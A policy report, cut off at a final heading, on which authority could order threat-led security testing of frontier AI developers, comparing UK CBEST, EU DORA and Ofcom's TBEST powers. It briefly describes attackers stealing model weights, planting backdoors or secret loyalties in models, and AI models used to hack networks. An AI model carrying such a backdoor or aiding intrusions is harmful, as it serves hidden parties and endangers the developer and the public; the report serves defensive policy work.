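# Which authority could run threat-led security testing of frontier AI developers

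## What threat-led testing is and what it would test at an AI developer

A threat-led test is a covert attack on an organisation's live systems that a few of its senior people have agreed to beforehand. Hired testers use intelligence about the organisation's real adversaries to copy their methods. In the European Union, financial authorities put banks, insurers, trading venues and payment firms through such tests and then follow up on the repairs. The testing authority is the public or private body that orders or oversees a test and receives its results.

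Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, also hold things that foreign states would like to steal. Skilled testers could attack them much as they attack a bank. It is unclear who could order such a test, see all the findings and make the company fix the weaknesses found.

### From intelligence to repairs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps for testing financial firms. The firm first picks the critical functions that the test will cover. An outside threat intelligence provider then spends about four weeks working out where the firm is exposed, which attackers would plausibly target it and how. The testers use the provider's report to plan an attack, and get at least 12 weeks to carry it out on the firm's live systems. They study its staff and infrastructure, break in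 (they may deceive employees to do so), move from the first compromised machine towards more valuable ones, and try to reach the targets in the plan. If they get stuck, the firm may, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test also covers the inner defences. Afterwards the testers and the firm's defenders each write a report and replay the attack together, and the firm draws up a repair plan.

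Within the firm, only the control team knows about the test. The firm keeps this team as small as possible because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would spoil the result. A test manager from the authority follows the test from start to finish and approves its main steps. Using live systems makes the test realistic but also risky. The European Commission warns of crashes, damaged systems and lost or disclosed data, which is partly why it asks for testers of the highest skill. At an AI developer, an accident might ruin a training run or cause an outage for millions of users.

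An ordinary penetration test is narrower than a threat-led test, which covers an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. A penetration test looks for technical weaknesses and configuration mistakes, often in a single system. Even if a penetration tester correctly reports that the server holding a company's most valuable files is well configured, a threat-led tester might target a contractor who has a password to it.

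An audit checks whether the company meets a set of written requirements. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists audits and independent government penetration testing as separate items in its design for a government-run security regime. The two can produce different results for the same control. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company requires two people to approve any access to a sensitive system, but someone has to try to get round the rule to find out whether one person can.

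### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are old, but the argument depends only on the large gap between them. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. RAND counted 38 ways of getting at the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

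Training methods are a second target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these "insights" as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the newest methods could save years. Methods are harder to guard than weights, which are large files that a company can lock up on a few servers. A method may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and many employees already know it or can find it in code, documents and chat messages. The people consulted for the paper rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible even for attackers with modest resources, so a test confined to computers would miss much of the danger.

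An intruder who controlled a developer's training systems could also try to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off, or a secret loyalty, where a model covertly serves somebody other than its apparent operator. *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses both. The developer's internal models are exposed as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on lab security, points out that companies keep versions without safety guardrails for research, along with models that have access to the training infrastructure.

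It is hard to say how much of this has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Lesser breaches have become public. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had given to a contractor, on the day it launched a limited release programme. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported a joint warning by three US agencies about Chinese "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs no break-in, so the warning is stronger evidence of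 foreign interest in the models than of intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described developers recruiting former intelligence staff, which suggests that they take this interest seriously.

### How secure the developers are

RAND's 2024 study grades security by the attacker it can probably stop, from Security Level 1 (SL1), for amateurs, to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged it impossible to reach at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out a standard for that level.

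The leading companies appear to be well short of that. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) records Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some merit, but Anthropic stated in its own risk report of August 2026 that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

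A threat-led test would give firmer evidence than an outside rating, and it would help most at the upper levels, where expert opinion is least settled. Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If the testers reached the weights, the test would show that the defences had failed and how. If they did not, the defences might still fail against a state with more time and a private stock of software flaws. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, judges that commercial testers can imitate criminals and some leading state groups but offer little assurance against the very best, and that no common standard yet exists for tests at that level.

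### Why a developer may spend too little on security

A developer has good reasons to protect its models, because a theft would damage its reputation and lose it intellectual property. The largest companies also have the money and skill to defend themselves. Mitch and colleagues give these points as an argument against government involvement, and several developers have published security commitments without any law requiring them.

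An AI developer bears only part of the harm when its model is stolen. Someone who uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids hurts people who have no stake in the company. Suppose a security measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of a theft by *p*. A company that considers only its own losses will pay for the measure if *c* is less than *p* × *L*, where *L* is what it would lose from a theft. If the theft would also do harm *H* to everyone else, the measure is worth having whenever *c* is less than *p* × (*L* + *H*). As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and do $90 billion of harm to others. A measure that lowers the probability of theft by one percentage point is then worth up to $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company. If the measure costs an amount between those two figures, the company has no financial reason to buy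 it.

Competition between developers widens the gap. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom Mehta quotes, says better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, and Mitch and colleagues argue that a developer that expects its rivals to skip them has a reason to skip them too.

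The case for compulsion depends heavily on the size of *H*, which nobody knows. Mitch and colleagues concede that, unlike in nuclear power, there is little precedent for how a security failure at an AI company would cause widespread social harm. They also warn that strict rules could burden small firms and help foreign competitors. Someone who thinks the outside harm is modest can reasonably prefer voluntary arrangements.

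### Testing the model and testing the company

Governments already test frontier AI, but they mostly test the models. A model evaluation examines what a model can or will do, while a security test of the developer examines whether an intruder could get in and take or alter something. People easily confuse the two because both often involve hacking, but the model does the hacking in a model evaluation, whereas the company is the target in a security test.

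The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, recently tested some of them on a cyber range, an artificial network for practising attacks. The range was harder than any the institute had built before. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it. The institute learned a good deal about what those models could do to somebody else's network, but nothing about whether a spy could copy their weights from OpenAI's servers.

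CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The intrusion tested the company's defences and showed a weakness that no model evaluation would have found. It was not a threat-led test, because the researchers were private and had no testing authority behind them.

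Most government access to AI developers is for evaluating models. The White House framework described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, August 2026), for example, covers the hacking abilities of advanced models, and companies take part voluntarily. Such evaluations bear on security only indirectly. Theft of a more dangerous model would do more harm, so a good evaluation helps to decide how much protection the weights need, but it doesn't show whether they have it. An agency with years of experience in evaluating models may have neither the staff nor the legal permission to attack a company's network.

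### Who might hold the authority

Five kinds of body are candidates.

- AI security institutes, such as the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already work with the developers and understand their models.
- Intelligence-linked cyber agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), know how state attackers operate and can draw on classified intelligence that the developers lack.
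- Regulators created by AI laws, among them the European AI Office and authorities in some US states, have AI developers as their direct concern.
- Existing sector regulators hold powers over other industries, some of which might stretch to AI developers.
- Industry bodies and licensed private verifiers, the latter being auditors whom a government approves to check a developer's compliance, could run tests under contract or under licence.

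Mitch and colleagues include government penetration testing in two of their four governance models. In the voluntary model, developers get wider access to government testers but can decline to use them. In the compulsory model, testing is combined with corrective action plans, rising penalties and the power to suspend operations. The testers might use the same methods in both, but the choice of model matters because a company can ignore their findings under the voluntary one.

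*AI Security Priorities* describes three ways tests go wrong when the tested organisation stays in charge: the organisation gives the testing team too few resources, restricts what the team may attack, or has no means of enforcing repairs. A testing authority could correct all three, but only with a standing power, meaning one it can use at any time without an incident, a suspicion or the company's consent. *AI Integrity* proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies run attack exercises at frontier companies. Under its proposal, participation could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts or a designation as critical infrastructure, but other frontier developers could still refuse.

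## What a financial supervisor does in a test and the power behind each act

Financial authorities in the UK and EU have a standing power to order threat-led tests. In the UK, three authorities have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014, using their general powers over the firms they supervise. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes the tests a specific duty. Officials do much the same work under both schemes, and that work would be fairly easy to copy for AI developers. The powers would be harder to copy because AI developers hold no licence comparable to a bank's.

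The three UK authorities are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA is a prudential supervisor, meaning a public body that continuously monitors the soundness of banks and insurers and can restrict their business. Private Banker International reported at the launch of CBEST that it was part of the Bank's response to a recommendation from its Financial Policy Committee to test and improve the sector's resilience to cyber attack. In the EU, under DORA, each kind of financial firm has its own competent authority, and the European Central Bank (ECB) is the authority for the most significant banks. A member state may name a single authority in its financial sector to handle all the tests.

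### Choosing the firm, the target and the testers

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024), the guide for participating firms, lists three ways a CBEST can begin. The PRA and FCA can pick a firm as part of their regular supervision, from a list they agree between them. A firm can propose a test for its own security programme, in consultation with the regulator. After an incident, the regulator can request a test to check that the firm's repairs work. The regulator alone decides whether a firm takes the test, according to the guide's table of responsibilities, although the guide also says that the regulator "requests" a test and sends an "invitation letter". The firm has 40 working days from the letter to contact its supervisors.

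EU authorities have less discretion over which firms to test. The European Commission's delegated regulation makes them require tests from systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the last two years, central counterparties and several other groups. An authority can exempt a firm if it assesses the firm's importance and technology risk and finds that a test is not justified. It can also add firms from outside the listed groups on the same kind of evidence. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, but the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often.

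The firm then names its control team. In the UK the regulator must approve every later addition or removal, and in the EU the authority validates both the original team and any changes. The team has to be senior as well as small. If the firm's defenders detect the testers and raise the alarm, someone on the team needs the rank to contain the response, ideally without explaining why.

The next step is to decide what the testers should attack. In the UK, the regulator drafts the scope, which lists the firm's "important business services", meaning those whose disruption could threaten financial stability or the firm's soundness, or cause intolerable harm to its clients. The firm proposes the systems that support each service, and the firm and regulator agree what the testers should try to do to them, such as steal data or stop a system from working. If a supplier runs one of the systems, the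 firm may have to include that supplier in the test. In the EU, the firm writes the draft, its board approves it, and the authority then approves it if it would make for an effective test. Writing the first draft gives the UK regulator more influence, but requires it to know the firm well. To write one for an AI developer, officials would have to know where the company keeps its model weights and which of its research systems can reach them.

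The firm hires the threat intelligence provider and the testers, but the authority controls whom it may hire. In the UK, both must come from a register of companies that the Bank has accredited. To be accredited, a company must belong to CREST, a membership body for cyber security companies, obey its enforceable code of conduct, and employ people with CREST certificates in managing threat intelligence or in running simulated attacks. To set up this scheme, the regulators reviewed CREST's existing way of accrediting companies, added requirements for finance, and worked with CREST and the industry on the tester qualifications. CREST also handles complaints between firms and their providers.

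The EU has no common register of testers. Article 27 of DORA requires testers to be of the highest suitability and reputation, to carry professional indemnity insurance, and either to be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or to follow a formal code of conduct or ethics. The delegated regulation requires an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier assignments. Before signing a contract, the financial firm must show the test managers evidence that the provider meets the criteria, and it may not sign if the authority judges that the provider falls short. If the firm cannot find a provider that meets all the criteria, it may hire one that does not, provided that it offsets the extra risk. With the authority's approval, a firm can also use its own staff as testers, but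 it must use outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must use them every time.

### The attack, the findings and the repairs

The intelligence phase takes about 10 weeks in the UK, compared with about 4 in the EU. UK regulators read the drafts, run a three-hour workshop with the firm and both providers, and expect the provider to work their comments into the final reports. The EU authority formally approves the intelligence report and then the attack plan.

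Neither scheme requires the authority to collect its own intelligence. CBEST initially drew on government as well as commercial sources, Private Banker International reported. Under the current guide, a commercial provider does the analysis, and the regulator checks whether the firm has signed up for the NCSC's free warning service, which includes feeds that firms cannot get elsewhere. An EU authority may give the provider a general picture of the threats to its country's financial sector as a starting point. This arrangement suits banks, whose attackers include many criminals whose past attacks are publicly known. It may suit AI developers less well if RAND's interviewees are right that most of the state attacks they know of have never become public.

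The UK guide allows about 14 weeks for the whole testing phase, from finishing the attack plan to reviewing the results, while the EU's 12-week minimum covers only the active attack. The testers usually report weekly to the control team and the authority. In the EU, the test managers must approve any change to the plan, including new targets or a new timetable, and they have a say in when the attack ends. If the defenders notice the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret and the authority decides whether to accept it. The firm keeps control of its systems throughout and can pause the attack if the attack threatens to do damage. DORA expressly excludes the authorities from the group that runs the risk controls, although test managers can send an inadequate risk assessment back to the firm before the attack starts.

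The UK scheme requires the firm and the provider to report each other for cheating. The provider must tell the regulator if it suspects the firm of leaving weak systems out of the scope, warning its security team, changing the final reports or pressing for a good result. If the provider manipulates the process, the firm must report it to CREST, which investigates.

After the attack, the authority learns what the testers reached and which defences failed, but it does not receive every technical detail. UK firms remove details such as personal data, server names and network addresses before they share a report with the regulator. EU test managers can ask for reports that leave out information an attacker could readily use. This protects the firms, because a regulator's archive of working routes into major banks would be worth stealing. An authority that tested AI developers would have the same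 reason not to keep a record of working routes into their systems.

Redaction could also help a firm hide bad findings. To prevent this, the UK regulators supply standard contract clauses that require the firm to hand over all of the providers' draft and final documents on request. The providers also assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks and how mature its own threat intelligence work is, and the firm cannot vet the results before the regulator sees them.

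CBEST has no pass mark. The firm drafts a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and the parties agree a final version. Supervisors then follow the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer, and the firm must officially confirm when it has finished each one. In the EU, the plan must give the root cause of every finding, the proposed repair, the people responsible for it and the risk of not fixing the weakness. The authority then issues an attestation confirming that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, which a firm could receive even if the testers captured every target. The attestation is meant to let authorities in other member states recognise the test.

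A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average, not counting the later supervision of repairs. The EU process can take longer. A firm that used all the time allowed for paperwork, with 4 weeks of intelligence work and the minimum 12 weeks of attack, would take about 60 weeks from the first letter to the repair plan, plus the time the authority needed for its own approvals.

### What the 2025 tests found

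The UK regulators also publish anonymised lessons for the whole sector. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, covers 13 tests. Testers most often imitated capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test.

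Most of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not patched or consistently configured their systems. Staff stored passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and helpdesks did not verify callers' identities. Some firms gave users and administrators more access than they needed, or did too little to separate development systems from live ones. Others had badly tuned monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack. Regulators want firms to change testers from one CBEST test to the next, and will ask for an explanation when a firm does not.

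These faults are surprising in a sector that has had CBEST for more than a decade. The tests may have changed habits less than the regulators hoped, or skilled testers may always find an old password somewhere in a large bank. It is hard to tell which without comparable figures for earlier years. The results show why a supervisor might want a live attack as well as an inspection. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasted the British tests with the regular but much milder assessments that US banks undergo.

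AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than banks. If six companies each took a test every three years, the authority would oversee only two tests a year, and readers of its published findings could often guess which company each one came from. The authority might have to share lessons from the tests privately among the developers, or wait several years before publishing them. The small caseload would limit the number of test managers it needed.

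### General powers in the UK, a specific duty in the EU

CBEST rests on general powers in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* rather than a statute of its own. Section 165 lets the regulators demand information and documents. Section 166 lets them require a report from a "skilled person", in practice an outside expert, on any matter about which they have demanded or could demand information. The FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* says that these reports can serve to diagnose, monitor, prevent or fix a problem, and that the firm pays for them. Section 166 is an awkward basis for a covert attack, because it entitles the regulator to a report but does not mention breaking into a live system. It would suit an independent check on whether a bank had fixed what the testers found.

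The strongest of the three powers is section 55M of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. A bank or insurer needs permission to do business, and section 55M lets the PRA impose new requirements on the firm without waiting for it to apply. One ground for doing so is that it is "desirable" to advance any of the PRA's objectives, so the PRA does not have to show that the firm has broken a rule or suffered an attack. Banks that receive the invitation letter know that if they declined, the PRA could plausibly use section 55M to require the test. It could also restrict part of a bank's business until the bank had made a repair.

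In the EU, a firm that refused a test would break the law, because the test is mandatory. Article 50 of DORA lets the authorities see any relevant document and carry out inspections. They can order a firm to stop a practice, impose penalties on the firm and on responsible managers, and publicly name the firm and its breach. They must give reasons for any penalty or corrective measure, and the firm can appeal.

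But DORA is less clear about whether the authority can force a repair. Article 50 allows corrective measures "for breaches" of DORA, and a weakness that skilled testers exploited is not automatically a breach. If a bank refused to fix it, the authority would probably have to show that the bank had failed in one of its wider duties to manage technology risk, or use its powers under banking law. The PRA would not have this problem, because its power under section 55M does not depend on a breach. A legislator writing a law for AI developers could take the duty to be tested from DORA and the power over repairs from UK law.

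### The eight tasks

Any authority that ran such tests on AI developers would have to perform eight tasks, and this report assesses each candidate against them.

1. Select and compel. The authority decides which organisations to test and can make them take part. In the UK it sends a request backed by section 55M. In the EU, Article 26 imposes the duty and the delegated regulation sets the thresholds.

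2. Approve scope. It makes sure that the test covers what matters most and does not avoid the weak spots. UK regulators do this under the CBEST guide, with section 55M in reserve. Article 26(2) of DORA requires the authority to validate the scope.

3. Supply or check threat intelligence. It judges whether the planned attack resembles what real adversaries would do, and contributes its own knowledge where it has any. The EU authority must approve the intelligence report under Article 10 of the delegated regulation. UK regulators comment under the guide, and could use section 165 to obtain the report if a firm withheld it.

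4. Set tester standards. It decides who is competent and trustworthy enough to attack a live system. In the UK this rests on the Bank's accreditation, which the guide makes a condition of any CBEST. In the EU it rests on Article 27 of DORA and Article 7 of the delegated regulation.

5. Oversee in secret. It follows the attack while it happens, approves changes and keeps the secret. Article 3 of the delegated regulation obliges the authority to take part in every phase, and Article 55 of DORA binds its staff to professional secrecy. The CBEST guide gives UK regulators a similar role.

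6. Receive full results. It learns of every significant finding, including those that embarrass the firm, though it may choose not to hold the technical details. UK regulators can rely on the contract clauses and, failing those, on section 165. EU authorities have Article 26(6), which entitles them to a summary of findings and the repair plans, and Article 50, which gives them access to documents.

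7. Compel repair. It can insist that the firm fix what the testers found, and check that it has. The UK powers are section 55M and, for an independent check, section 166. The EU powers are those in Article 50, with the limit on corrective measures described above.

8. Certify and share lessons. It confirms that the test was sound and passes on what others can learn from it. Article 26(7) provides for the EU attestation. CBEST sets minimum criteria that a test must meet to count as a CBEST, and the regulators publish their findings as part of ordinary supervision.

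The tasks differ in how much legal force they need. A firm may object to being selected or to making repairs, so an authority without compulsory powers can select firms or require repairs only while the firm agrees. Overseeing an attack or judging an intelligence report depends more on skill. The European Commission expects test managers to be able to advise and to challenge the testers' proposals. To do that, and to give the firm a reason to listen, they must understand attacks as well as rules and be able to tell a serious attack path from a trivial one.

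### Keeping test managers apart from supervisors

The EU rules require a test manager and at least one alternate for every test. Authorities had learned from TIBER-EU, the ECB's older framework for threat-led tests, that having two is valuable. The European Commission also "strongly" encourages authorities to consider not letting test managers supervise a firm while its test is running, unless the authority is short of staff or expertise.

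The Commission wants the roles kept separate so that the test is an occasion for learning and stays confidential. A control team that deals directly with the firm's own supervisor may worry that every weakness will count against the firm in its next review, and so may try to steer the attack towards the stronger systems. It is also harder for a supervisor to keep the test secret if they routinely meet the firm's head of security, who must not know that an attack is under way.

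The separation ends with the test. The firm's supervisor receives the summary of findings, the repair plan and the attestation, even if another authority ran the test. The European Commission wants test managers and supervisors to work closely at this stage so that the supervisors interpret the findings correctly. A control team knows all this from the beginning, so the separation can reduce its temptation to protect the firm but cannot remove it. Keeping the findings from the supervisor altogether would probably make firms more open, but the supervisor would then struggle to enforce repairs.

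The UK separates testing from supervision less sharply. Its regulatory teams include both supervisors and cyber specialists, and the supervisors follow the test through planning, attack and repair. This makes it easier for them to use what they learn from the test in later supervision. It is difficult to measure how much less candid this makes firms, because nobody can count the weaknesses that a firm has kept out of a test.

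### Whether the authority has to be a supervisor

Many of the officials' acts depend on their long relationship with the firm. UK regulators can write the first draft of the scope because they already know which services a bank provides and which of them the economy relies on. EU authorities consider earlier supervisory reviews when deciding which firms to test. The relationship also helps after the test. A bank that delays its repairs will have to deal with the same supervisor on other matters and at its next test, which gives it a reason to cooperate that a single fine would not. As a last resort, the supervisor can restrict the bank's licence.

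TIBER-EU gives reason to doubt that only a supervisor could run tests of this kind. If that were so, AI developers, which have no supervisor, would be out of reach until a government created one. The ECB launched the framework in 2018 as a voluntary scheme that national authorities could adopt, well before DORA made any test compulsory. In the Netherlands, the AFM (the Dutch financial markets regulator) and the central bank had been supervising firms in such tests since 2021, according to the AFM's *DORA update*.

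The voluntary scheme, TIBER-EU, worked well enough for the EU to base its law on it. The delegated regulation copies its method and structure. According to the recitals to DORA, as reproduced by Springlex, member states may name a single testing authority partly to draw on the expertise that authorities had gained from the scheme. Authorities had evidently learned to approve scopes, assess threat intelligence and oversee attacks when no statute required the tests.

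The firms that volunteered for TIBER-EU tests already had financial supervisors, so the framework does not show that a body with no power over them could have persuaded them to take part. A bank that received a proposal from its central bank was in a different position from an AI company that receives one from an institute without such power. The framework's history also provides little evidence about firms that would rather not take part. In the recitals to DORA, lawmakers judged it unlikely that parts of the financial sector without testing schemes would adopt them voluntarily on a meaningful scale. That was a prediction by people justifying a new law, but their decision to make the tests compulsory suggests that they did not expect volunteers to be enough.

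DORA also allows the work to be divided. Where a country has not named a single testing authority, a supervisor may delegate any testing task except deciding which firms must be tested. It may delegate only to another authority in the financial sector, so a bank supervisor could not use this provision to pass its tests to a cyber agency.

A law for AI developers need not keep that restriction. One body could choose the companies and enforce repairs while another, with better testers or better intelligence, oversaw the attack. A new authority could fill some of the gaps in its knowledge if it had the power to demand information, and it would learn more with each round of tests. The law would have to require the two bodies to share what they knew, as the EU rules do where the testing authority and the supervisor are separate. It would also have to create a sanction to replace the bank licence,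 because good relations with a developer might break down over a finding that was expensive to fix.

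## Telecoms and nuclear regulators that run attack tests

Two regulators outside finance can have the companies they oversee tested with simulated attacks. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can order a telecoms company to test its live network with the techniques of real attackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs exercises in which a mock assault team tries to break into a power plant. Both ran such tests before the law provided for them.

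Ofcom's position is closer to that of an AI authority, because a company can provide a telecoms network in the UK without an individual licence (mobile operators do need licences for radio spectrum). The NRC licenses every plant, but unlike the financial rules, its law requires the government to define the attacker that a company must be able to stop.

### From a voluntary scheme to a legal power

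Ofcom adapted its scheme, TBEST, from CBEST. According to Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* (2023), testers imitate an attack by a well-resourced state or large criminal group to test how well a telecoms company detects, contains and responds to it. Ofcom then works with the company to make sure it fixes any weaknesses in good time. The NCSC and the government department responsible for telecoms are partners in the scheme. A contract notice, Tenderbase's *Development and Maintenance of the TBEST Scheme*, adds that testers copy groups that government and commercial intelligence providers consider a threat to the sector.

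Companies take part in TBEST voluntarily, and Ofcom once had little leverage over a company that declined. It had been responsible for network security since 2011, but Lindsey Fussell, a senior Ofcom official, told a committee of MPs that operators had basically decided for themselves what security was necessary (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2021). Ofcom could fine them no more than £2 million. A large telecoms company therefore had much less reason than a bank to accept an invitation to be tested.

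An NCSC review of the telecoms supply chain concluded that both the operators' approach and Ofcom's powers needed strengthening. In its impact assessment, *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*, the UK government rejected keeping the old framework because it did not match the threat.

Parliament then passed the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, which added security duties and powers to the Communications Act 2003. They took effect on 1 October 2022. Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify and reduce the risks of a security compromise and to prepare for one. Regulations under the Act also require them to test their own networks periodically.

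### What Ofcom can order

Section 105N of the Communications Act lets Ofcom assess whether a company is complying with its security duties, or have someone else do so. The company must cooperate and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. Under section 105O, Ofcom can serve an "assessment notice" that requires the company to test its network or arrange for someone else to test it. Ofcom can specify the exact test or describe the kind it wants. It does not need an incident or a suspicion first.

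Two subsections make the power suitable for threat-led tests. Section 105O(3) extends the tests to premises and to people involved in providing the network, so testers could try to talk their way into a building or deceive an administrator. Section 105O(4) allows a test that risks causing a security compromise, damage to property or loss to a person, but only if the test uses techniques that a real attacker might be expected to use. If Parliament had required every test to be harmless, it would have ruled out most attacks on live systems.

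Ofcom cannot enter homes, demand legally privileged documents or make unwilling employees give interviews, but these limits would hardly affect a test. Appeals are a bigger obstacle, because the company need not start the test until the time for appealing has passed or any appeal is over. Ofcom can shorten the wait by stating in the notice, with reasons, that the test is urgent. The company then gets at least 14 days, and an appeal no longer suspends its duty to test. The company can ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to remove the urgency statement or change the timetable, and the court's decision is final.

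These sections do not mention keeping a test secret from the company's defenders. Ofcom could presumably specify a test that only a control team may know about, but an appeal would involve lawyers, more executives and perhaps a public hearing. Ofcom also intends to send companies draft notices for comment where appropriate. A law for AI developers could reduce the problem by putting the duty to be tested in the statute, as DORA does, so that a developer would have less to appeal against when told of a test.

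Ofcom can demand copies of documents through an assessment notice to see the results. It can also demand security information under section 135 of the Communications Act, including information the company would have to generate.

As under DORA, the power to order repairs depends on a breach. Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* explains how it will use these powers. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds for believing that a company is contravening a security duty, it can issue a notification setting out the remedial action to be taken. It can also order interim steps while the case continues, if certain conditions are met. Ofcom may find a breach easier to establish than an EU authority would, because the Communications Act defines a security compromise to include anything that "enables" unauthorised access, and a weakness that let testers in seems to fit that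 definition. But Ofcom would probably still have to show that the company's measures against such weaknesses had not been appropriate and proportionate.

At the 2021 hearing, an MP said the maximum fines were 10% of annual turnover or £100,000 a day. Fussell replied that these matched what Ofcom could already impose for other telecoms breaches, and that fines, especially maximum ones, would not be Ofcom's first response.

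### How Ofcom has used the power

TBEST is collaborative and remains voluntary. Under the draft policy, a company that takes part regularly may be less likely to face a compulsory test, because taking part gives Ofcom assurance about the company's overall security. Technology's Legal Edge (2026) reported that consultation on the draft would close on 4 August 2026 and that a final version was expected later that year.

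Ofcom has made little use of the compulsory power. It served no assessment notices in the first two years, according to its *Security report for the period October 2022-October 2024* (2024). In its report on the following year, Ofcom (2026) did not list assessment notices among the powers it had used and recorded no enforcement under the 2021 Act. It promised more inspections and "targeted testing" in the year ahead. The report includes the numbers of companies, incidents and security measures but not the number of TBEST tests, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many companies volunteer. The financial regulators are more open, at least about how many CBEST tests their published lessons draw on.

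Ofcom has relied mostly on written questions. It supervises 38 large and medium-sized companies, and by September 2025 it had assessed their progress on 67 of the 258 measures in the government's code of practice. Ofcom acknowledged in its first report that the written questions were unlikely ever to give a complete picture of compliance.

In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers linked to the Chinese state spied on targets in 80 countries. While responding to it, Ofcom found that some major companies needed to get better at hunting for intruders already inside their networks. Written answers can miss this weakness, but a threat-led test would directly measure how well a company hunts for intruders. Companies reported only nine cyber incidents to Ofcom in the year to September 2025, and Ofcom was investigating whether that low figure was accurate.

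A reasonable explanation for the delay is that the code's measures fall due in stages until March 2028, and Ofcom would learn less from attacking a network whose owner still had time to install the required defences. Its £17.5 million fine on BT under the new duties suggests that it is willing to enforce them, although the fine was for a failure in handling emergency calls. Nobody yet knows how a telecoms company would respond to a compulsory attack test that it did not want.

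### The NCSC's advice and Ofcom's decision

Ofcom leaves judgements about national security to others. The government's code of practice is based on the NCSC's assessment of the threats to telecoms networks. Fussell told MPs that Ofcom would accept the NCSC's guidance on national security if the two disagreed, but that Ofcom alone would decide whether a company had complied and whether to take action.

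Several MPs doubted that Ofcom could enforce security rules without making security judgements of its own. Kevan Jones, a member of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, asked how many Ofcom staff would have STRAP clearance, which is needed for highly sensitive intelligence. Fussell said a small number already had it and Ofcom would clear more if necessary. This problem would be worse for a testing authority than for a regulator that checks written answers, because a test manager has to judge whether a planned attack resembles what a hostile state would do.

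Five years later, Ofcom still depended on the NCSC for this knowledge. Natalie Black, another senior official, told MPs that Ofcom was "not an operational organisation" and looked to the NCSC for leadership on threats (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2026). She also said it was too hard to share information with the NCSC. Her evidence was on a bill about wider network security rules, whereas Fussell had expected no such difficulty under the telecoms law. An AI authority that relied on a cyber agency for intelligence would need a clear legal right to receive it.

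The staffing was more manageable. Ofcom expected to need 40 to 50 new people and £6 million to £7 million a year for all its new telecoms security work, and testing is only a small part of that. It finished recruiting in early 2024, more than a year after the law took effect.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

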